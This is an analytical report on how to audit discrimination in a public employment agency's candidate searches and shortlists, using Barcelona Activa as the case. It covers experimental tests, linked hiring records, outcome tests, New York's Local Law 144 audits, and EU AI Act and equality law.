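**Shuffling the results.** Suppose analysts shortlist 15% of the first 30 profiles and 3% of the rest, regardless of sex. If the platform puts 40% of the men but only 20% of the women among the first 30, analysts will shortlist 7.8% of the men and 5.4% of the women, a ratio of 0.69. If the results are shuffled, the ratio should rise to about 1. If the ratio rises only to 0.90, the platform's order caused most of the gap, and the remainder comes from the analysts' judgements or from differences between the profiles.

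If the agency shuffles the full list for an open vacancy, the best candidate could end up on page five and miss out on the job. The agency can run the test on closed vacancies instead, though analysts may read less carefully when nobody will get the job. It can also swap only candidates whom the platform rates almost equally. This is fairer to job seekers, but it measures only the effect of moving up a place or two, which may be too small to detect.

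If two analysts both start from the employer's vacancy, their shortlists may differ because of their search keywords or their choice of candidates. If they instead receive the same list of results, only their choices can differ. Comparing the two versions of the test shows how much the keywords matter. The agency can send the employer everyone on either shortlist, so no candidate loses a place because of the test.

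Evidence from Jobindex suggests that such pairs may not differ much. Kaya and Bogers found that differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance from job to job. That figure probably understates the recruiters' influence, because with about 23 contacts per job, chance alone makes the balance vary a lot. More importantly, recruiters can all make the same mistake. If every analyst at an agency types only *encargado*, any two of them will produce similar shortlists that omit the same women.

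A variation of this test detects habits that the analysts share. The agency hides names, ages and sex from one of the two analysts, chosen at random for each vacancy. If analysts shortlist more women when they can't see this information, they were reacting to it. If nothing changes, the gap has some other source, such as the way analysts treat career breaks, or the profiles still reveal who is a woman, as job titles in Spanish often do.

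An agency that can't spare a second analyst can instead hide these details for a random half of its vacancies. To detect a rise in women's shortlisting rate from 8% to 10%, it would need about 3,200 entries for women in each half, or more if the same women come up repeatedly. Barcelona Activa's records averaged about 8,000 entries a month, roughly half of them for women, so an agency of that size could collect enough within a few months.

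The agency should run the replays first because they use saved searches and put no job seeker at risk. If women are missing from the results, the agency can correct the keywords, filters or matching straight away. If women appear as often as they should but low on the list, it should test the order of the results next. If women appear near the top and still don't reach the shortlist, hiding names and ages is the better test.

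## From shortlist to job: what hiring records can add

A woman on the shortlist still has to get an interview and an offer, and then accept the job. The gap between women and men can grow, shrink or reverse at any of these steps, so an audit that stops at the shortlist measures access to employers but not to jobs.

### How gaps combine across stages

Suppose women do slightly worse than men at each of three stages.

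| Stage | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst shortlists | 9% | 10% | 0.90 |
| The employer interviews | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |
| The employer hires | 18% | 20% | 0.90 |
| All three stages | 0.73% | 1.00% | 0.73 |

Each of the three stages passes the four-fifths benchmark with a selection-rate ratio of 0.9, but the process as a whole fails it with a ratio of 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The agency and the employer could each check their own decisions and see no reason to investigate.

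The multiplication works only if each stage starts with exactly the people who passed the previous stage. If the employer also interviews people who applied to it directly, its interview ratio describes a different group, so the auditor can't multiply it by the agency's.

A later stage can also offset an earlier one. If the ratio is 0.75 at shortlisting, 1.00 at interview and 1.25 at hiring, the overall ratio is 0.94. This could happen if analysts set a higher bar for women, because the women who cleared it would be stronger candidates than the shortlisted men. But their higher hiring rate would not help the women whom the analysts wrongly left out. The agency should still correct its shortlisting, even though women and men get jobs at almost the same rate.

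Galdón-Clavell found that age groups differ less in hiring than in shortlisting. This looks like an example of such an offset, but whether it is one depends on how complete the hiring data are.

### What "hired" means in Barcelona's records

Galdón-Clavell compares the makeup of the people recorded as hired with that of the registered pool, even though the agency did not systematically collect results after the shortlist. Most likely, some hires were recorded irregularly. An employer may have phoned with the news, or an analyst may have marked the successful candidate when closing the vacancy. The paper doesn't explain who marked candidates as hired or what evidence they needed.

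The absence of the status is just as ambiguous. A shortlisted candidate without it may have lost to someone else, turned the job down, or started work without anyone telling the agency.

A rough count suggests that some hires may be missing from the records. The audit's figures imply at most about 3,300 hires in five years, but the agency's 2024 pace of about 973 a year would give nearly 4,900. This gap isn't proof, because the service may have been smaller in the audited period, which also included the pandemic. An audit should show the number of recorded hires for each year beside the agency's own published totals.

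Missing hires matter most if they are more common for one group. The recorded impact ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' reporting rates. If women's true hiring ratio were 0.80 and employers reported 70% of the women they hired but only 60% of the men, the recorded ratio would be 0.93, the same as Barcelona's figures imply. The true gap in hiring could therefore be substantial even though the records show near-parity. If employers reported men's hires more often, the true ratio could instead be above 1.

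Employers may report outcomes more fully for some groups of candidates than for others. A hospital with a personnel department may answer the agency's follow-up message while a small building firm ignores it, and the hospital probably hires more women. An employer that claims a subsidy for hiring someone under 30 has to document the hire, so young people's jobs may be better recorded. An employer that rejected every foreign candidate has a reason not to report the outcome.

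The auditor can partly check whether missing hiring results distort the comparison between women and men by counting the vacancies with no recorded result and comparing their shortlists with the rest. Comparing women and men within each vacancy that has a result also helps. An employer that reports whom it chose has given the outcome for everyone on that shortlist, so differences in reporting between hospitals and building firms no longer distort the comparison. The findings still cover only the employers that answered.

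### Linking candidates to hiring declarations

A public agency need not rely on employers' replies if it can use records that employers have to file anyway. In France, employers must declare each hire to the authorities, giving the date, the type of contract and the employer. Researchers have linked these declarations to the public employment service's register of job seekers. Swedish researchers have done the same with monthly earnings records.

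A city agency like Barcelona Activa doesn't run the national social security register, so it would need an agreement with the office that does. The agency would send that office each candidate's identity number and a code. The office would look up the person's jobs over the following year, remove the identity number and return the job details with the code. The auditor could then use the code to match the job details to the pipeline entries.

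The file should cover everyone the agency considered, including people who never reached a shortlist. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether those people found work elsewhere or stayed unemployed.

The register is unlikely to identify the vacancy. The Swedish earnings records include an employer number but no vacancy number, so the researchers inferred the job from the application and the person's start date. An auditor in Barcelona could count a match if a shortlisted candidate started work for the right employer within three months of the handover.

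This rule will sometimes be wrong. A large hospital may have hired the candidate for a different post, and if a company hires through a temporary-work agency, the register may list that agency as the employer. To estimate the number of false matches, the auditor can apply the same rule to candidates the analyst did not shortlist. Few of them can have got that job, so most of their matches must be coincidences or direct applications.

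Permission is another obstacle. The Swedish researchers had approval to link the data for research only, and the employment service could not use the linked data in its daily work. A one-off audit may therefore be easier to authorise than continuous monitoring.

### Which outcomes to measure

"Hired" treats a permanent full-time post and a two-week contract as the same result. Linked records let the auditor separate them.

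| Outcome | Question it answers | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Any job within six months | Did the person find work at all? | The agency may have had nothing to do with it |
| This job | Whom did the employer choose? | A large employer may have hired the person for another post |
| Pay | Do women and men get equally well-paid jobs? | Part-time pay looks low unless the auditor converts it to an hourly rate |
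| Contract | Is the job permanent or temporary? | Some sectors offer few permanent contracts to anyone |
| Hours | Is the job full-time or part-time? | A register doesn't show how many hours the person wanted |
| Duration | Does the job last? | People who started recently have had less time to leave |

The first outcome is measured per person and the second per pipeline entry. If someone has entries for thirty vacancies and then finds one job, counting "any job" for each entry would record thirty successes.

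Comparing pay only among people who got jobs can also mislead. Suppose 5 of 100 women get jobs paying €2,000 a month and 10 of 100 men get jobs paying €1,800. The women with jobs earn more, but average monthly earnings across all 100 people in each group are €100 for women and €180 for men. An audit should report both comparisons.

More hires don't necessarily mean that job seekers are better off either. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that the value of recommending a vacancy depends on both how good the job is for that person and the chance of getting it. Suppose a job seeker has a 30% chance of getting a job that would make her €200 a month better off, and a 10% chance of getting one that would make her €900 a month better off. On average, the first is worth €60 a month to her and the second €90, before subtracting the costs of applying and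 of rejection, which the researchers' full model includes. An agency that judged itself only by hires would still steer her towards the first job.

They tested this idea in two field experiments with the French public employment service. Job seekers clicked on and applied for more jobs when the algorithm took account of both preferences and hiring chances. The researchers estimated the gain in welfare from the model, rather than by following people into their jobs. They also found that ranking jobs by how likely people were to apply came close to the best possible ranking. An agency could therefore learn a lot by recording which vacancies its candidates want.

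### Gender gaps in French job recommendations

The French and Swedish studies are about systems that recommend jobs to people, whereas Barcelona's analysts recommend people to employers. The studies' methods of measuring outcomes transfer to an audit like Barcelona's, but their effect sizes don't. A job seeker can ignore a recommendation or apply without one, but an employer may never learn of someone an analyst leaves off a shortlist.

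*Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) used past hires as a benchmark for an algorithm that the French service had helped develop but was not using. The data covered 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million job advertisements in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022. The algorithm learned from about 242,000 hires, without access to anyone's gender.

Among job seekers registered in one week of 2022, the top job recommended to women paid 2.3% less on average than the top job recommended to men and involved 2.9 fewer hours a week. When the researchers compared women and men with similar qualifications and search criteria, such as desired occupation, pay and hours, most of the difference disappeared and the pay gap fell to 0.4%.

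They then compared the gaps in the jobs people had found with the gaps in what the algorithm would have recommended to the same people.

| Women compared with similar men | Jobs they got | Jobs the algorithm recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.0% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Weekly hours | 1.1 fewer | 0.7 fewer |
| Permanent contract | 3.4 points less often | 2.7 points less often |
| Male-dominated occupation | 14.1 points less often | 5.8 points less often |

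The differences between the two columns are statistically significant only for hours and occupation. The results support the conclusion that the algorithm did not widen existing gaps. They don't show that the recommendations are fair, because employers' discrimination may have shaped the hires used for comparison. The gaps in the jobs people applied for were similar, which suggests that much of the difference arises before employers choose. Adjusting for desired pay may also hide part of the problem, since women who expect low offers may ask for less.

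Bied and colleagues also trained a version that suppressed signs of gender in the data. It narrowed the gaps, but the rate at which it ranked the job a person eventually got among its top 20 recommendations fell slightly, from 36.6% to 34.8% for women and from 33.3% to 32.0% for men. The paper describes this as a loss of access to employment, which goes too far because the rate measures how well the algorithm predicts jobs that people found without it. Recommending a better job instead of the one a person found would count as a mistake.

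### Two experiments linked to employment records

Past hires can't show what would have happened if the service had acted differently. For that, researchers need an experiment.

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 800,000 French job seekers in late 2019. A random two-thirds received emails recommending particular employers, chosen from about 40,000 that the service expected to hire. The researchers used compulsory hiring declarations to track everyone for four months.

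The emails had no detectable effect on the chance of finding a job, which was about 19%. The chance of finding a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points from a base of 15%, but a difference that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the emails had no effect. The estimate for long-term jobs was slightly negative and also compatible with no effect.

The result was clearer for particular employers. Recommending an employer raised the probability of the person going to work there by 18%, from about 0.042% to 0.049%. A count of people who found any job would not have revealed such a small change. The change was small partly because few people acted on the emails. In a follow-up survey, which only 26% answered, respondents reported applying to about 7% of the employers recommended to them, and the researchers estimate that they would have applied to 6% anyway.

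In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested an algorithm that recommended vacancies on the Swedish public employment service's job board, based on what people with similar interests had clicked on. A random half of the 1.9 million users could see recommendations, and a random half of the 605,000 vacancies could appear in them. The researchers had employment records only for users who had registered as job seekers. Among these users, recommendations raised the share who found work by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, a relative increase of 0.7%.

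Randomising the vacancies as well let the researchers separate new employment from people taking one job instead of another. A recommendation made someone 10% more likely to work for the recommended employer, but part of this came from such switching. Across all the vacancies the algorithm picked for them, including those it never displayed, the net gain was about 2%. Extra applications would have added 3.1%, but they succeeded less often than the ones they replaced, which reduced the gain by about one percentage point. Competition among applicants made almost no difference.

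These figures are preliminary. An undated seminar abstract by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot gives a similar effect on employment, 0.6%, but puts the increase for the recommended workplace at 5%. Neither the French nor the Swedish experiment found a clear difference between the effects on women and men.

An agency that draws up shortlists could run a simpler experiment. When two candidates are equally suitable for the last place on a shortlist, the analyst could pick one at random and look both up in the hiring register a year later. Over many vacancies, the comparison would show how much being shortlisted improves someone's chances of getting that job or any job, and whether it helps women as much as men.

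### The outcome test

Auditors can also use hiring records to examine the analysts' decisions without knowing every candidate's qualifications. The economist Gary Becker proposed this method, called the outcome test, for lending. If banks hold minority borrowers to a higher standard, the ones who get loans should repay more often than other borrowers. Likewise, if analysts hold women to a higher standard than men, employers should hire a larger share of the shortlisted women than of the shortlisted men.

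But the shares can differ even when analysts apply one standard to everyone, such as shortlisting every candidate with at least a 20% chance of getting the job.

| Chance of getting the job | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (not shortlisted) | 30 | 50 |
| 20% (shortlisted) | 30 | 40 |
| 50% (shortlisted) | 40 | 10 |
| Expected hires from the shortlist | 26 of 70 (37%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The shortlisted women do better because more of them are far above the bar, not because the bar is higher for them. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The test compares averages, but discrimination shows up at the margin, among the weakest candidates analysts accept from each group. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) makes the same point about employers, who can apply a single hiring standard and still hire women and men who differ in average quality.

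Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, reduce the problem by flagging discrimination only when a group has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate among those selected. In the table, analysts shortlisted women more often than men, so the combined test correctly flags no discrimination.

Gaebler and Goel prove that, under one assumption, decision makers must be holding the group to a higher standard when both signs are present. The assumption is that the proportion of women among candidates consistently rises or consistently falls as the candidates' chances of success increase. In the table it rises, from 38% to 43% to 80%. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption was approximately true in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, but did not test it on recruitment.

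The assumption can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other. In one of their invented examples, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and the first group repays more often, so the combined test wrongly finds discrimination. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, had already shown that the same selection and success rates can arise from discrimination against either of two groups. Comparisons by country of origin are a particular concern because analysts may find it harder to judge a foreign diploma or an unfamiliar employer.

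In Barcelona's published figures, women seem to have been shortlisted less often than men but hired more often once shortlisted. A rough estimate from the figures on working hours puts women's overall shortlisting ratio at about 0.85. Their hiring ratio was 0.93, so shortlisted women would have got jobs at about 1.09 times the rate for shortlisted men. That would suggest women had to meet a higher standard to be shortlisted. But the difference would disappear if employers were 9% more likely to report hiring a woman than hiring a man. The calculation also pools vacancies with shortlists of different lengths, which could create a gap on its own. The agency would need linked hiring records and a comparison within vacancies before drawing any conclusion about its analysts.

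Even with complete records, the outcome test can miss discrimination, because getting a job, unlike repaying a loan, depends on an employer's choice, and the employer may discriminate too. Suppose an employer rejects most women, and the analyst, knowing this, shortlists only the few women the employer is likely to accept. Shortlisted women and men might then get jobs at the same rate. The outcome test would not detect a problem, and the only visible sign of one would be the low shortlisting rate for women.

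## Audits required by law and what their figures prove

Galdón-Clavell could choose which stages and groups to compare in Barcelona. In New York City, employers that use certain hiring software must have it audited every year, and the city prescribes the calculation. In the EU, the AI Act regulates how companies build and use such software, while equality law determines whether an unequal outcome is unlawful.

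### What New York requires an auditor to calculate

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Since July 2023, the city has been able to fine employers and employment agencies that use such a tool without an independent audit from the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

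If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios, with the most-selected group as the reference. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The ratios do not cover age or disability.

The calculation applies to the step where the employer uses the tool. The city's guidance gives the example of software that screens CVs and schedules interviews. An employer using this software needs an audit of who gets an interview, even though the employer makes the final hiring decision later.

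The city's worked example also shows that ratios for small groups are unstable. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90.

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is still only a quarter of men's.

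The rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. The combined figures can therefore hide a large gap at one employer or in one occupation. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Auditors must report how many people had no recorded sex or race, and they may not infer either from names or other data. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish its size and selection rate.

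Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action on a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied with it, though the employer may have broken the city's separate discrimination law.

### How many employers published audits

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, but no audits from employment agencies.

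The 18 reports amount to 5% of the sample, but this isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside these companies knows how many the law covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report proves neither compliance nor a violation. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

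Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the four-fifths benchmark. But employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, since a low ratio could help someone sue. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market fall below the benchmark.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted even if only one is low. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing women and men alone.

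Missing data makes both the good and the bad results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could be if everyone with missing data belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. The assumption is extreme, and the figure drops to 28% if these applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

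The city's worked example has 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the 250 rejected people were all women instead, the ratio for women would fall only from 0.98 to 0.81, because the data include three times as many women as Black applicants.

Other audits revealed little about real hiring. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Such scores are unrelated to anyone's sex or race, so they can't reveal bias in the tool. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job.

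### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

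Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt ten of the review's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

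Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because candidates usually can't tell whether an employer used a tool that needed an audit. The department has since become more active in general. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use.

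### Would a New York audit have cleared Barcelona Activa?

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would look only at women's shares of registered and hired candidates, which were nearly equal, and conclude that the system was non-discriminatory. Her claim does not match the city's rules, although she knows the law well. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which she wrote with González Sendino, describes software that their firm built to help employers comply with it.

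Most of Barcelona's searches would probably not need an audit under New York City's law. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so the city's guidance excludes tools that scan a résumé bank or invite people to apply. The law also covers software only if a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much weight they get, so a keyword search with filters chosen by an analyst would not qualify. People who signed up for a vacancy would count as applicants, but the agency would need an audit only if qualifying software had scored or sorted them and analysts had relied on it heavily.

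If the law applied, the auditor would look at who moved forward after the agency used the tool, which in Barcelona means the shortlist. Women's overall shortlisting ratio was an estimated 0.85, so the published summary would show a gap. To measure the software's selections separately from the analysts', the auditor would need the list of profiles each search returned, which the agency did not save.

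The auditor also would not have had to reach a verdict. The law sets no pass mark, although some auditors declare that a tool has "passed".

Galdón-Clavell is right that such an audit would have missed most of what she found. A single ratio of 0.85 would not show that the gap was concentrated in full-time and mid-salary jobs. The law's categories don't include age, so the audit would have missed the low ratio for women aged 46 to 55 and the absence of anyone over 55. It also would not have compared the pay of the vacancies matched to women and men, since pay is not a selection rate.

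New York's rules are stricter than her own audit in one respect, because they require a count of the people in each group and of those whose group is unknown. A table of these counts would have shown the conflict in her figures on missing gender.

She also cites the New York studies as proof that the law fails to detect disparities, but more than half of the audits in the later study reported a ratio below 0.80. The law's weakness is that employers can withhold such results, or publish them and change nothing. She describes the 391 employers as "covered" by the law, which Wright and colleagues say they could not establish.

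### What regulators have found by inspection

An inspector can examine settings and contracts, which a table of ratios leaves out. The UK's ICO audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, as TalentClue's filters for sex and age did. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. Some collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part.

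The ICO then examined employers' use of automation in *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, drawing on accounts from more than 30 employers. It concluded that many were probably making decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, which UK law allows only with extra safeguards. It also told employers that do involve people to give every candidate at a given stage the same human review.

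The ICO acknowledges that the findings come from voluntary conversations, not "an audit or investigation". Employers with something to hide were less likely to volunteer, so the problems may be more common among employers that did not take part. The executive summary uses the word "many" without giving the number of employers.

The warning about human review also matters for the people a semi-automated search leaves out, whom the analyst may never see. A person made the decision if the analyst set a filter that excluded them, but that is much harder to argue if the platform ranked them 400th by a method the analyst doesn't understand. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could argue that the same reasoning applies to a ranking of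 candidates, though the court has not decided that.

Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, reports that Sweden's data protection authority opened a review of a public employment service on 5 November after tips and press coverage, including a claim in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a statistical tool used by the service discriminates. The tool helps staff decide which job seekers should join a support programme called Rusta och matcha. The authority is examining how the tool works, what the service tells job seekers about it, and whether it makes automated decisions. It planned to visit the service in late November.

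The Swedish tool profiles job seekers to allocate support, not to find candidates for a vacancy, so it is closer to Austria's AMS algorithm than to TalentClue. If the authority finds fault with it, the finding won't show that database searches are unfair, but it could clarify what a public employment service has to tell job seekers about software that affects them.

### When the EU AI Act covers a candidate search

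The AI Act applies only to an "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives sorting or filtering a database by set criteria as an example of software outside the definition.

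The answer for a platform like TalentClue therefore depends on how it matches candidates, which the vendor has not disclosed.

| How the platform finds candidates | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Exact words and filters | Probably not |
| Near matches, using spelling rules or a synonym list that people wrote | Probably not |
| Similar meanings, using a trained language model | Probably yes |
| A ranking learned from recruiters' past choices | Yes |

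If the platform uses AI, the Act may class it as high-risk. Annex III lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The words "in particular" show that these are only examples, so a search for people who haven't applied probably counts as recruitment too. The EU rules are broader than New York's on this point.

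The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. A tool that ranks candidates by suitability almost certainly does that.

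The rules for high-risk recruitment systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by that date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act made an exception for systems intended for use by public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It isn't obvious whether this exception covers a general recruitment platform that has a city agency among its customers.

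The Act gives different duties to the vendor, as provider, and the agency, as deployer.

| | Vendor | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it | Assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, and register its use |
| Data | Check training and test data for possible bias | Make sure the data it enters is relevant and representative, where it controls that data |
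| Information | Write technical documentation, and instructions that explain the system's limits | Tell candidates that it uses the system, and explain the system's role in a decision if they ask |
| Human control | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Assign trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
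| During use | Monitor the system's performance, and report serious incidents | Monitor its operation, warn the vendor of risks, and stop using it if necessary |

These duties would give an agency some of the information that Barcelona Activa lacked. For example, the vendor's instructions must describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

The Act's requirements would not produce an audit like New York's or Barcelona's. The Act does not require an agency to calculate or publish impact ratios, and for recruitment systems the vendor carries out the assessment without an outside auditor. Six months of logs would also be far too little for a study of five years of shortlisting. An agency that wants longer logs, or whose platform falls outside the Act, has to write log retention into its contract.

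### How EU law treats indirect discrimination

Equality law applies whether or not the software is an AI system. In the warehouse example, a search for *encargado* missed most of the suitable women, and a court would not need to know whether the search involved machine learning.

Directive 2006/54 bans indirect discrimination between women and men in access to employment, including selection criteria and recruitment conditions. Two directives from 2000 contain similar bans, one covering ethnic origin and the other covering age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Under all three, a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary.

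A filter that removes all women is direct discrimination, and the agency could defend it only in the rare case where the job genuinely requires a man. The rules on age are looser because a state may allow an age limit that serves a legitimate employment policy, such as a hiring subsidy for young people.

Once a job seeker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side, which must prove that there was none. Spain's Law 15/2022 on equal treatment likewise requires the other party to show an objective, reasonable and proportionate justification once the claimant has provided well-founded indications of discrimination.

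Statistics can help shift the burden of proof to an employer. In the Danfoss case of 1989, a union showed that men at a Danish company earned 6.85% more than women on average, and nobody could tell how the company set individual pay. The Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system is wholly opaque and the figures cover a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate. A job seeker could make a similar argument about a shortlist with no recorded criteria, although the ruling concerned pay and a court might not extend it.

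Getting the figures is harder for someone outside the organisation. In 2012 the court ruled that Galina Meister, a software developer, had no right to learn whom a German company had hired instead of her, but that a complete refusal to disclose this could count as evidence of discrimination. In Schuch-Ghannadan, a 2019 case about an Austrian university, the court accepted general labour market statistics from a claimant who could not reasonably obtain more specific ones.

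**Justifying a practice.** Once the burden of proof has shifted, the agency or employer has to explain why it needed the practice. The agency in the warehouse example would probably fail, because typing *encargada* as well would have taken almost no effort and found most of the missing women.

A requirement for five years' experience could be lawful if a supervisor with less experience would endanger people, but not if two years or a practical test would be enough. The Court of Justice used this reasoning in the Kalliri case of 2017, about a Greek rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men. The court accepted that some police work requires physical fitness, but noted that height does not establish fitness and that the police could test fitness directly.

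### Why no fixed ratio decides a case

The British case Seymour-Smith concerned a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that those figures alone did not appear to show a large enough difference, but that a smaller gap might be sufficient if it persisted for a long time. A majority of the British judges then decided that the gap had persisted long enough to count as a disadvantage for women, but the women who brought the case lost because the judges found the rule justified.

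A ratio well above 0.80 was enough to require a justification, and the outcome of the case then depended on that justification. A much lower ratio may prove nothing if it is based on only a few people. The Court of Justice told national judges to ask whether the statistics cover enough people and whether they reflect only chance or a short-term effect. Judges also need to know whom the figures compare, because a ratio for everyone in a city is weak evidence about a job that requires a nursing degree.

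Barcelona's ratio of 0.758 for full-time jobs is strong on the first two points because it covers five years and a very large number of entries. It is weaker on the third, since it combines thousands of vacancies and may include women who turned the job down. A claimant would also have to name the practice that caused the gap, which the audit doesn't identify. The figure would be more useful alongside evidence about a particular search or requirement. Someone passed over in 2026 would also need newer figures, especially as the gap had narrowed by 2022.

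### Who could be answerable

Responsibility depends on who controlled the practice that caused the disadvantage.

| Cause | Who would probably have to justify it |
|---|---|
| The employer demanded experience that the job doesn't need | The employer, and perhaps the agency for applying the requirement |
| An analyst filtered out women | The agency, and the employer if it asked for a man |
| The platform gave a low rank to profiles that nobody had updated recently | The agency, which might then have a claim against the vendor |
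| The employer rejected the women on the shortlist | The employer |

Spain's Law 15/2022 expressly requires public employment services to guard against indirect discrimination, and lists anonymous CVs as one way to do it. The law took effect in July 2022, so it covers only the last two months of Barcelona's records. However, older Spanish and EU rules already banned discrimination in recruitment.

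An agency would find it hard to defend itself by blaming the vendor. If a court has shifted the burden of proof, the agency must explain the search's result. Barcelona Activa could not have explained TalentClue's ranking, which the vendor does not disclose. A contract that gives an agency this information also protects it in court.

The vendor's liability is less certain. Vendors don't decide who gets a job, and discrimination claims usually target whoever does. Law 15/2022 applies to private companies operating in Spain, so a claim against a vendor is conceivable, for instance if its default settings hid older candidates from every customer. From December 2027, a vendor of high-risk AI could also face penalties under the AI Act. New York makes employers and agencies, not vendors, responsible for the audit, although vendors often hold the data an auditor needs.

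None of this matters until someone brings a case, and a woman whom a search missed doesn't know that she has one. Spanish law allows public equality bodies and certain unions and associations to sue when the people affected are hard to identify. They could start with an audit's figures and ask the court to order the agency to produce any saved searches behind them.
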